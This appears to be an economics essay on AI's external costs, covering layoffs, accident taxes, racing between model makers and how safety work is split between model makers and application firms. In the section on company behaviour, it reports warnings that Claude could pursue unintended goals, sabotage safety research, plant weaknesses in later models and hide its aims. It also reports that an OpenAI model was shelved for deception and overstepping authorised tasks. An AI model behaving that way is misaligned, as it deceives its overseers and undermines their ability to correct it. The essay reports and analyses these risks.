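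Local ownership doesn't solve the problem. Even when every shareholder lives in the region, payments to the model maker leave it.

Neither model establishes how real firms behave. A trade association that got its members to act together could help if the choice is like the one Banerjee and Wang describe, but every member would have a reason to cheat if it is like the layoff trap.

### What carries over to accidents and misuse

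Here too, a firm weighs only the part of the harm that it bears, and that part shrinks as the harm spreads over more people. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision of the founder at the start of this section, who would still keep most of the $100,000, but a charge of $150,000 per launch would.

The layoff trap and the accidents harm different people, though. A single owner of all five firms would avoid the layoff trap because the lost sales would be its own, but it would have no such reason to worry about strangers whose data its software leaked. Reducing competition can therefore prevent the layoff trap without preventing accidents. Firms in the trap can also gain from a tax that returns the money to them, whereas each founder would lose a $98,500 gain if a charge stopped the launches.

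Accidents are also harder to tax than automation. A government can count automated tasks, at least roughly, from payrolls and purchasing records. The risk of an accident depends on what a product does and how carefully the firm built it. A contract checker and a tool that controls factory equipment may use the same number of tokens, so a tax per token would charge both firms equally and give neither a reason to add safeguards.

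*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of that harm unpriced. How much this matters depends on the decision being taxed. In the five-firm example, a tax of $14, half the correct rate, would cut automation from 63 to 49 percent. If the government returned the money, this would recover three-quarters of the profit the firms lose by automating too much. But a founder charged $75,000, half the correct amount, still makes $25,000 and launches anyway. The charge would stop only the launches that earn less than $75,000.

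Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare AI disaster to within a factor of two, so a tax is a poor tool for preventing one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses using the revenue to pay for regulators who can write and enforce rules.

### Benefits that builders don't capture

Outsiders can gain from a launch too. If the founder's product also brought them $80,000 of benefits, society would be $30,000 better off with the product ($100,000 plus $80,000 minus $150,000). The $150,000 charge would then stop a worthwhile launch. The right charge is $70,000, the harm minus the benefit.

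Cheaper goods are the most obvious benefit. When a competitor starts selling a $20 subscription for $5, each existing customer saves $15 a month. Most of this is money that firms used to keep, so it is mainly a transfer from firms to customers. But the lower price also creates new value for people who can now afford the product and would never have paid $20.

Better defence against attacks also benefits people who don't pay for it. Imagine a founder whose product finds security flaws in software. One customer pays for a search, and the founder reports a flaw in free code that thousands of other companies use. They are all safer once the code's maintainers fix it, but only the one customer has paid. If building the product would lose the founder $20,000 and save other people $150,000, the founder won't build it, and society misses out on $130,000. This is the opening example in reverse, and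 it calls for a subsidy. Attackers could also use the tool to find flaws, so the net benefit depends on whether maintainers fix them first.

In the layoff model, firms can also automate too little. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs and earned 20 percent more than before, each automated task would bring the industry $10 of extra sales. With five firms, the firm that automated the task would get only $2 of that, so each firm would automate 72 percent of tasks when 80 percent would be best for all of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention data centres and energy projects as possible sources of better jobs. They think this outcome is less likely, because workers who lost their jobs in past upheavals usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

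Nobody knows in advance which case will apply. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell argue that any fixed policy is therefore dangerous, because a tax designed for AI that replaces workers does great damage if AI makes them more valuable instead. TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) describes their alternative, a tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when wages rise. This deals with uncertainty about wages but doesn't help with accidents, since wages may be rising when one happens.

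### "My contribution makes no difference"

A founder might accept all of this and still say that one small product can't matter. There are several arguments about whether that's true, some better than others.

The weakest argument is that nobody will notice 15 cents. If a million people each lose 15 cents, they lose $150,000 in total, whether they notice or not. The mistake is to confuse the harm the founder bears with the harm the founder causes. In the layoff trap, if the number of firms rises from five to 10,000, each firm's share of the sales lost when it automates a task falls from $7 to about a third of a cent, but the total loss it causes is still $35.

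It is harder to answer a founder who says that someone else will launch the same product anyway. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of this, and that the competitor's product would be just as harmful and just as profitable. By holding back, the founder gives up $100,000 and prevents only $15,000 of expected harm. The competitor will probably earn the money instead, so society's expected gain is $5,000, which is a small result for what is asked of one person.

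But this is an argument against relying on individual restraint, not against a rule that binds everyone. A rule that also stops the competitor prevents the full $150,000 of harm.

The same reasoning can favour a careful founder. If the competitor's product would cause $200,000 of harm, launching first and taking its customers could prevent $50,000 of it. But nearly every founder can believe this about their own launch, and if the competitor launches too, the harms from both products may add up.

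Some harms happen only when enough firms act. Suppose the whole $1.5 billion loss occurs if at least 5,000 founders launch. If a founder knows that 10,000 will launch, dropping out alone won't prevent the loss, because 5,001 founders would have to drop out. If nobody knows how many will launch, each founder has some chance of being the one whose launch triggers the loss. If that chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm from each launch is again $150,000.

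The fees a founder pays to a model maker raise a similar question, because they are a tiny part of the money funding the race between model makers.

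## Does customers' money speed up the race between model makers?

With 1,000 customers, the business selling the hypothetical $20 product spends $8,000 a month on tokens, or $96,000 a year. If running the model costs its maker 15 cents per dollar of sales, as SemiAnalysis estimated for Anthropic, the maker has about $82,000 of that left for salaries, research and the next model.

Those fees also help the maker raise money. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. Its sales that quarter were running at about $46 billion a year, so investors valued it at roughly $21 for each dollar of annual sales. At that ratio, the product's fees correspond to about $2 million of company value, and Anthropic can sell shares based on that value. It spends the proceeds on compute (chips, data centres and electricity).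 More compute lets it train a stronger model, which brings in more customers.

The $21 is an average that partly reflects hopes of growth, so losing one customer might not change the company's value. But business customers as a group clearly matter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on them.

### What customers pay and what investors advance

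Anthropic's accounts make it possible to separate the two kinds of money.

| Anthropic's money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Sales, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses, same months | $17.5 billion |
| Raised from investors by late October | $141 billion |
| Cash on hand in late October | $131 billion |
| Shares sold in November, publicly and privately | about $120 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for compute | $900.9 billion |
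| Part of those commitments due by September 2027 | $70.7 billion |

Customers already cover most of the running costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Rijo reports that its expenses included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The two cash figures in the table suggest that Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money. They come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who covers AI.

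Investors' money makes Anthropic's promises to pay for compute believable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the first year, slightly more than a year of sales at the third quarter's rate. About $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic can pay the first year's bills from cash if it has to, but after that it needs many more customers or many more investors. Kahn points out that its profits would suffer badly if demand slowed, because it would still owe the money.

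Google depends much less on this loop because it can pay for AI with advertising revenue. It also planned in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending in 2026. Application firms supply only part of that money, so if they all stopped buying, Anthropic would be in trouble long before Google.

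### Customers also compete with research for chips

In the short run, more customers can slow a model maker's research. A chip answering a lawyer's question can't train the next model at the same time, and a company can't get many more chips overnight. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute years in advance. When it needs more than it planned for, it has to pay extra. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

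Over several years the effect probably reverses, because a company that expects more customers orders more chips and can later use some of them for research.

Adding chips speeds up research less than proportionally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. A model maker that uses half of its compute for research gets through this period in 18 months, while one that uses a quarter takes 22 months. The delay is only four months because compute in the scenario keeps doubling every six months, and because doubling research compute makes progress only about 40 percent faster.

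Losing half its customers might therefore delay a model maker by only a few months, if it lost half its research compute as a result. The delay could be longer if investors also lost confidence and its compute grew more slowly. For the scenario, Gan assumes this does not happen.

### Why more competitors can mean less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes the firm more likely to win, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. A disaster hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

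Each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed when there are more firms in the race. To see why, suppose each firm has 100 units of resources and spends 50 on speed, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending on speed. If one of two firms moves 10 units from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 54.5 percent, a relative gain of about a tenth. If one of ten firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 11.8 percent, a relative gain of almost a fifth. The move makes the firm's own AGI equally more dangerous in both races, but the relative gain is nearly twice as large with ten firms.

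If the same total resources are split among more firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

Firms may race even when they expect to lose money by it. Suppose the winner of another invented race earns $100 billion if all goes well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that would cost every firm $20 billion, whether it raced or not. The prize is then worth $60 billion on average, and each firm's expected share is proportional to its chance of winning. The expected cost of disaster is $8 billion per firm.

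| Number of firms | Expected result for each firm that races | Expected result for a firm that drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | +$4 billion | −$8 billion |
| 7 | +$0.6 billion | −$8 billion |
| 8 | −$0.5 billion | −$8 billion |
| 10 | −$2 billion | −$8 billion |

With ten firms, all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the risk of disaster and gives up its chance at the prize, so it stays in. The example keeps the risk at 40 percent however many firms compete, while in the actual model the risk rises with the number of firms, which makes a crowded race even worse.

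Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "critical market size" for the point where the expected result turns negative. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the market is below or above this size. When there are few firms, more resources can give each of them room to improve safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work. Above the critical size, extra resources make a disaster more likely.

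This gives some support to the idea that customers' money can make AI safer. If only a few firms are racing and they still expect to gain from AGI, higher sales could pay for more safety work without slowing the firms down. But high sales may also attract new model makers, which makes the race riskier. Nobody has measured how close today's market is to the critical size.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, because they leave fewer firms in the race. A cautious government project can help too, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down. A firm that credibly commits to moving carefully can also help, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry.

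Mergers between model makers would hurt application firms, whose best protection against a supplier is being able to switch to another. A founder who divides spending among three model makers for this reason helps keep all three in the race.

### Launch now, or test first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a less one-sided conclusion about competition. They study two firms that have already built their AI and must each decide whether to launch it now or test it for a period first. The AI may be unsafe, and testing doesn't always reveal this. Launching does, and the firm can then withdraw the product, but only after the public has suffered some harm. The firm pays for part of that harm.

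Launching first wins a larger share of the market, and Choi and colleagues give several reasons why. Early users supply data that improves the model, a company with a better model can use it to speed up its own research, and customers who have built a model into their work find it costly to leave.

Suppose each firm would earn $50 million if both tested first and $40 million if both launched now. If a firm that launched alone would earn $60 million and leave its competitor with $20 million, both would launch now, although both would earn more if both waited. If launching alone would earn only $45 million, neither would want to go first. But each would still launch if it expected the other to, because it would earn $40 million by launching and only $20 million by waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to fear of missing out. Good evidence that its competitor will wait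 might persuade a firm in that position to wait too.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If two products are so alike that they share the same faults, each firm can let the other launch first and learn from what happens. Both may then wait even when launching would increase their combined earnings. In the model, as the AI becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from launching too early to launching too late. Once the risk is high enough, they all wait, whether they compete or cooperate.

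The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about failures. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a disaster may be final, and no firm can learn from a competitor's mistake. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, an assumption that fits a faulty chatbot better than AI that has escaped human control.

Choi and colleagues also work out that a single firm should pay for the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit, so that it launches when society gains. If customers gain $1.50 for every dollar of the firm's profit, the firm keeps two-fifths of the benefit and should pay $40 of every $100 of harm. With two firms, this isn't enough, because the advantage of being first still tempts them to rush.

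That temptation is stronger when customers are slow to leave, but sales on the marketplace OpenRouter suggest that many leave quickly. When customers leave quickly, a lead is less valuable in the long run, but a model maker also has to keep releasing new models to hold on to its sales.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan tries to quantify the race. In the 18-month scenario, three competing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made them all move at the pace best for the group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

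The labs race because each wants to win the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan compares these two reasons by removing one at a time. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap between 75 and 4 percent, but removing the other reason first gives a different result. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap. It explains 44 percent in a version of the scenario where the original chance of catastrophe is 25 percent.

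These figures follow from the scenario and don't estimate how fast real companies would go without competition. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of competition so that labs choose that speed. The labs in the model pursue a prize that comes at the end, and customers' payments aren't part of their goals. The model therefore can't show how much of the race comes from selling AI today.

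Gan's most useful result is that when one lab slows down alone, its competitors slow down only part of the way, so most of the danger remains. That is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about commitments. Gan says that competitors' response depends on how the prize is shared.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice they publish late and keep some work secret, and anything they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

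Five model makers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits. The audits could lower risk, but the accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model the labs have as much reason to race as before.

### Do the companies behave this way?

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company said that Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. If Claude pursued goals that its makers didn't intend, the company warned, it could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic also warned that its models were getting better at hiding their aims, and that the whole insurance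 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

A company has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so readers can't tell from these warnings how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will not slow down alone. By his account, it accepts outside evaluators inside the company but wants any limit on pace to apply to the whole industry. He says its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails. Rijo reports that a week after the first filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress.

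In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have stopped it from releasing a model, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The models predict all this, but it would also suit a company that simply didn't want to slow down. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. Anthropic can't blame its shareholders either, because it is a public benefit corporation, and its prospectus says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects.

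Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar offer in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why that might be. In its model, each of two firms would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop first. If a firm finds out quickly that its competitor has stopped, both eventually stop. If it finds out slowly, or if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until a disaster happens.

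In their model, better monitoring also has a drawback. A firm that can quickly check whether its competitor has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before it stops too. This matters less when monitoring is very fast, because the firm that stops first can expect the other to follow soon.

OpenAI provides the best evidence that companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

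A firm that cared only about being first would have released the model that OpenAI shelved. But businesses that use a deceptive model may lose money and go elsewhere, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait even if it cared nothing about outsiders. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and shelving one model doesn't necessarily slow research on the next.

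A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that put mainly other people at risk.

### Is the customer responsible?

Some people think that anyone who builds on these models shares the blame for the race. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a Chicago-trained economist who says he loves markets, argues that markets are probably leading the world towards a superintelligence nobody can control. On this view, an application firm speeds up the race by paying the model maker and by making the model useful to people who would never have used an API, which attracts more customers and investors.

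The usual reply is that one firm's spending is too small to matter. The invented product's $96,000 is about 1/700,000 of Anthropic's sales. If Anthropic's research compute rose by that proportion and stayed higher, the 18 months in Gan's scenario would end about 21 seconds sooner.

By the same figures, and if no competitor reacted, those 21 seconds would add roughly 1 in 18 million to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed everyone, that would be about 450 deaths on average, which few founders would call negligible. This estimate is only as reliable as the 75 percent scenario it is based on.

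A better reason to doubt the 21-second estimate is that it depends on the founder's money turning into extra compute, and Anthropic already had $131 billion in cash. If Anthropic is short of chips or electricity rather than money, another $96,000 won't help it much. The money may buy a chip that a competitor would otherwise have used. Even so, thousands of customers together affect how many data centres investors will fund, and the supply of chips can grow over a few years. One customer's effect is probably well below 21 seconds but above zero.

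A second reply is that revenue also pays for safety research. It does, but how much this helps depends on how labs divide their compute. Gan's scenario assumes that labs put 50 percent into making models more capable and 5 percent into making them safer. Even if every lab raised the safety share to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. A founder who wants to pay for safety would do better to donate directly to independent researchers, since that money wouldn't also pay for a stronger model.

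A founder's choice of model may matter more than the decision to start a business. If the product used a model of last year's quality, at $0.62 per customer instead of $8, the firm would spend $7,440 a year on tokens instead of $96,000. It would also stop rewarding whichever company releases the strongest model first. A translation business could do this more easily than a programming business, whose customers tend to want the newest model.

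## Who pays for safety, the model maker or the business that uses the model?

A travel agency's website chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an example like this because two companies could have prevented the mistake. The model maker could have trained the model not to give legal advice, and the agency could have trained its own version on real questions from its customers. Both options cost money, and each company would rather the other did the work.

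Tsoy's paper and two earlier ones work out how much each company will do for safety. They disagree about whether regulation can make things worse, mainly because they make different assumptions about when the companies agree on a price and how a firm reacts to an unsafe model.

### Splitting the work and the revenue

In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) studied how a model maker and an application firm improve a product together. Their game is about performance rather than safety, but the later work on safety builds on it.

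The model maker and the business that uses the model first agree how to split the revenue. The model maker then improves the model as much as it likes, and the business improves it further for its own field, such as law or medicine. The game doesn't include accidents, so nobody bears their cost.

Suppose each point of performance brings in $1, and the model maker and the business that uses the model split the revenue equally. Either company can add 10 points for $1, 25 points for $6.25 or 50 points for $25, so each point costs more than the one before. The model maker gets 50 cents for every point it adds, so it stops at 25 points, because the next one would cost 51 cents. The business then adds 25 points of its own and stops for the same reason. The product reaches 50 points, and each company makes a profit of $18.75, which is $25 of revenue minus $6.25 of cost.

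A single company that owned both businesses would do 50 points of each kind of work, because it would keep the whole dollar. The product would reach 100 points and earn $50, compared with $37.50 for the two separate companies combined. The separate companies do too little because each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half the revenue from it.

In this example, the product reaches 50 points however the companies divide the revenue, because a split that encourages one discourages the other. The split matters when their costs differ. If the model maker's work cost twice as much as the firm's, even a model maker that could dictate terms would take only two-thirds of the revenue. The other third pays the firm to make improvements that would cost the model maker more.

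Many firms can adapt the same model, and some will do no work on it. A firm that keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue will make an improvement worth a dollar if it costs 30 cents. If the improvement costs 60 cents, the firm will sell the model unchanged, even though the firm and the model maker together would have gained 40 cents. Laufer and colleagues call such a firm a free rider. Adding nothing isn't always wasteful, though, because the same improvement wouldn't be worth making if it cost $1.20.

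### How a weak minimum can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) turns this into a game about safety by adding a regulator. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the model maker, for the application firm's finished product, or for both. The companies then agree on a split and do their work in the same order as before. If either walks away, neither earns anything. Accidents still have no separate cost, but a less safe product brings in less revenue.

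Their worked example uses the costs from the example above, divided by 100. Without a rule, the finished product has 50 points of safety.

Now suppose the regulator requires at least 49 points, which the product already exceeds, and makes only the application firm responsible. If the companies still split the revenue equally, the model maker can stop doing safety work. The firm then has to supply all 49 points itself, at a cost of $24.01. Its half of the revenue is $24.50, so it makes 49 cents, which is better than walking away. The model maker's profit rises from $18.75 to $24.50, and the product is less safe than it was before the rule.

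A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With a minimum of 38 points, the model maker still earns slightly more by doing nothing than by doing its usual share, so safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 37.5 points, it earns more by doing its usual share, and the rule has no effect. The table applies the game's formulas to several rules, with revenue split equally in each case.

| Minimum safety | Points from the model maker | Points in the finished product | Model maker's profit | Application firm's profit |
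| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | 50 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| 38 for the finished product | 0 | 38 | $19.00 | $4.56 |
| 49 for the finished product | 0 | 49 | $24.50 | $0.49 |
| 60 for the finished product | 5 | 60 | $29.73 | $0 |
| 50 for the model maker | 50 | 75 | $12.50 | $31.25 |
| 50 for the model maker and 100 for the finished product | 50 | 100 | $25.00 | $25.00 |

In the paper's own version of the example, the companies know about the 49-point rule when they agree on a split. Their combined profit is highest when the model maker gets about 88 percent of the revenue. They then share the work equally, but the product still has only 49 points, and the other company makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues found the same fall in safety when they simulated other common ways of bargaining. They also proved that, with costs of this shape, some minimum just below the unregulated level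 will reduce safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

A minimum safety standard for the finished product can't lower safety if it is at least as high as the level the companies would have chosen anyway. But to set such a standard, a regulator has to know that level, which differs between fields. In a simulation with three application firms, a minimum that applied only to those firms lowered safety in two of the three fields.

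A safety minimum for the model maker alone raises safety in the example, because the firm adds its usual 25 points to whatever it receives. But the model maker pays for this, and would leave the market if the minimum were above about 68 points. The firm can also use the model in a risky way without breaking any rule.

Minimums on both companies can leave both better off. Each would be willing to do 50 points of work if it were sure the other would too. Without a rule, the firm has a reason to break a promise to do 50, because it works last. Once the model maker has done its 50 points, the firm makes $31.25 by adding 25 and only $25 by adding 50. The model maker can foresee this, so it never does the extra work. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. Two companies could write the same promises into a contract, but only if they could measure safety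 well enough to enforce the contract.

### One model maker and ten competing firms

Tsoy studies a single model maker that supplies several competing firms with similar products, such as rival travel agencies, whereas the application firms in Laufer and colleagues' model don't compete with one another. In Tsoy's model, the model maker first decides how much safety work to do, and each firm then negotiates a fee with it. Next, each firm decides how much safety work to add. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce, and their total output determines their prices.

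The firms bear the cost of accidents, through damaged reputations and fines. The model maker bears none of it directly. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b ÷ x^β, where x = k + n^ρ

Here a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with the basic model. The firm can reduce this extra cost by increasing x, its effective amount of safety data. Doubling x halves the cost of accidents if β is 1, but reduces it by only 29 percent if β is 0.5.

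The firm collects k batches of data itself, and the model maker collects n, counting the basic model as one batch. The model maker's data help every firm, but they are less useful to a travel agency than questions from its own customers, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 25 batches from the model maker are worth 5 of the firm's own.

In an invented case with ten firms, β is 1, ρ is 0.5 and a batch costs anyone $1,000. Accidents reduce a firm's profit by $100,000 with the basic model, and by $100,000 divided by x with x effective batches. The firm wants 10 effective batches in total, because an eleventh would cost $1,000 and save only $909.

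The ten firms would make more total profit if each stopped at 5. A firm that has fewer accidents than its competitors has lower costs, so it can take some of their customers. In this case, if the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical), three-quarters of what a firm gains from safety comes out of the other nine firms' profits. When all ten firms improve, none takes customers from the others, and much of the saving goes to buyers as lower prices.

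As in the layoff trap, competition reduces the firms' profits, but here it also makes products safer, which benefits buyers. If buyers' gains count alongside the firms' profits, the best level is 9.7 batches, almost exactly what the competing firms choose.

### Why the model maker may do too little

In Tsoy's model, the AI model maker pays for no accidents but still cares about safety, because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. Each firm works out how much better off it is with the AI model than without it, after paying for accidents and its own safety work. The fee gives the model maker a share of that gain, and the size of the share depends on its bargaining power.

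Suppose the share is half and the fee is a flat subscription. The model maker stops at 6.25 batches, which are worth 2.5 batches to each firm, and each firm adds 7.5 of its own. One more batch would cost the model maker $1,000 and save the ten firms about $2,000 in total. The model maker would get only half of that saving, about $1,000, so it would gain nothing.

The cheapest way to give every firm 10 effective batches is for the model maker to collect 25. That would cost it another $18,750 and save the firms $25,000. The model maker would recover $12,500 through higher fees, leaving it $6,250 worse off and each firm $1,250 better off.

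If all ten firms paid the model maker $625 each, they would cover its loss and still be ahead. But each firm would do even better by letting the other nine pay, since it would get the safer model either way. Tsoy's firms can't solve this free riding within the supply chain in their fee negotiations, because each negotiates separately, after the model maker has decided how much work to do.

If the model maker charged per token, it would stop at about 4.1 batches rather than 6.25. A token fee raises the cost of every sale, so the firm loses customers as well as money. In this example, each dollar of token fees reduces the firm's profit by about $1.23, which makes it harder for the model maker to recover its safety spending. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, so the per-token version is closer to the real market.

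With ten firms, the model maker's reluctance makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, because the firms make up the difference. That changes when there are many firms. In the table, the size of the market is fixed and fees are flat again.

| Number of firms | Effective batches from the model maker | Each firm's own batches | Total for each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
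| 20 | 5 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

In a more crowded market, each firm using the model sells less, so it has less to lose from accidents and does less safety work. The model maker does more, because it can sell the same safety work to more customers. With 30 firms, the model maker does all the safety work but still does too little, since the best total, counting the benefit to buyers, would be about 8 batches rather than 6.8.

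Competing firms, however many there are, will choose more safety than would maximise their combined profit, but adding more firms can still make each product less safe. An application market with thousands of small firms is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

Tsoy expects similar results with several model makers, as long as firms find it costly to switch between them. Firms could then negotiate lower fees, but the amount of safety work would stay the same. A firm that uses an open-weight model has to do all its own safety work, so its product may be less safe in markets where the model maker would otherwise have done most of it.

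### Why the papers disagree about regulation

In Tsoy's model, a minimum never makes products less safe. Requiring each of the ten firms to have 9 effective batches changes nothing, because they already have 10. If the minimum is 12, each firm collects two more and the model maker does the same as before. If the regulator instead requires the model maker to collect 25 batches, the firms cut back their own work and still end up with 10. Safety stays the same but costs $6,250 less in total. Regulating only the model maker would make products safer only if the regulator required more than 100 batches. A rule that strict could drive the model maker out of the market, and a very strict minimum for the firms could make them stop using AI.

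The difference comes partly from how an application firm reacts to an unsafe model. In the backfiring game without a minimum, the firm adds 25 points however safe the model is. If the model maker did nothing, the product would have only 25 points and the model maker would earn $12.50. A 49-point minimum protects the model maker from that result by forcing the firm to make up the whole shortfall. Tsoy's firms already make up the shortfall without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the model maker nothing new to exploit.

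The timing of the deal also matters. In the backfiring game, the companies agree on a split before anyone starts work, and the model maker keeps its share even if it leaves all the work to the firm. Tsoy's firms negotiate after they know how safe the model is, so a model maker that leaves them more work has to accept a lower fee.

Tsoy's explanation is instead that the backfiring game uses a simple cost curve and doesn't directly model competition or bargaining. This is only partly right, because the game does include bargaining, but earlier.

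Real deals have features of each. Most application firms can try a model before they spend much on it, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. That is close to Tsoy's timing. A customer that commits to several years of spending has agreed to pay for models that don't exist yet, which is closer to the backfiring game.

Under both descriptions, a minimum safety standard for the model maker doesn't lower safety unless it is strict enough to drive the model maker away. For a regulator that doesn't know which description fits, the risky choice is a weak minimum for application firms alone.

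### Harm that neither company pays for

All of this assumes companies make more money when their products are safer. In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety raises revenue, while in Tsoy's model it saves the firms money. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what buyers get for their money, but leaves out any harm accidents do to people.

Suppose that, with the basic model, accidents also cost outsiders $300,000 for each of the ten firms, and that safety data reduce this harm at the same rate as the firms' own losses. The firms would still stop at 10 batches, because they don't pay the outsiders' losses. About 20 batches would be best for the firms and outsiders together.

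Even then, more safety work isn't always better. In an appendix, Tsoy accounts for harm to people and finds that safety work can increase some of it. Fewer accidents lower firms' costs, so they sell more, and the extra sales cause more of any harm that training can't remove.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a business pays the full cost of checking what its AI system produces, while the tools and knowledge that come out of those checks help everybody. If the business also pays for little of the harm the output causes, it has little reason to check.

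Whether the model maker or the application firm pays may matter less than one would expect. Tsoy considers a rule that moves part of the application firms' accident costs to the model maker. The model maker raises its fees to cover them, and the amount of safety work doesn't change. Making the companies pay for harm that neither paid for before usually does increase safety work, but it also reduces their profits and so their incentive to invest. If fees adjust this easily, it matters more whether anyone in the supply chain bears the full cost than which company is charged.

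Tsoy's formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer with more data. It doesn't cover catastrophes, as the paper acknowledges. A company has little data on a disaster that has never happened, and it can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $5 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion accident, its own expected loss is $5,000, while everyone else's is nearly $10 million.

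### Who does the work in practice

Application firms do some safety work themselves rather than leaving it all to the model maker. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that other people trained, and surveyed 86. Fourteen of the 16 said they tested for failures. In the survey, most developers described testing, security measures and checks on their data as regular or priority work. The developers were describing their own work, though, and may have exaggerated how careful they are.

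Half of the 16 left some of the work of preventing failures to the companies that supplied their models or other services. One said that many people choose Meta's models because "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Only five said they studied information about a model's risks before using it. Limited resources may be one reason. In the survey, 83 percent agreed that a shortage of staff made the work difficult, and 74 percent said the same of money and time.

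Developers were also more likely to give low priority to testing for misuse (27 percent) than to testing for bad model behaviour (16 percent). Yet when Gao and colleagues classified 874 incidents from a public database, they found that 28 percent involved malicious use and 31 percent involved irresponsible use or too much trust in the software. Some incidents fell into both groups.

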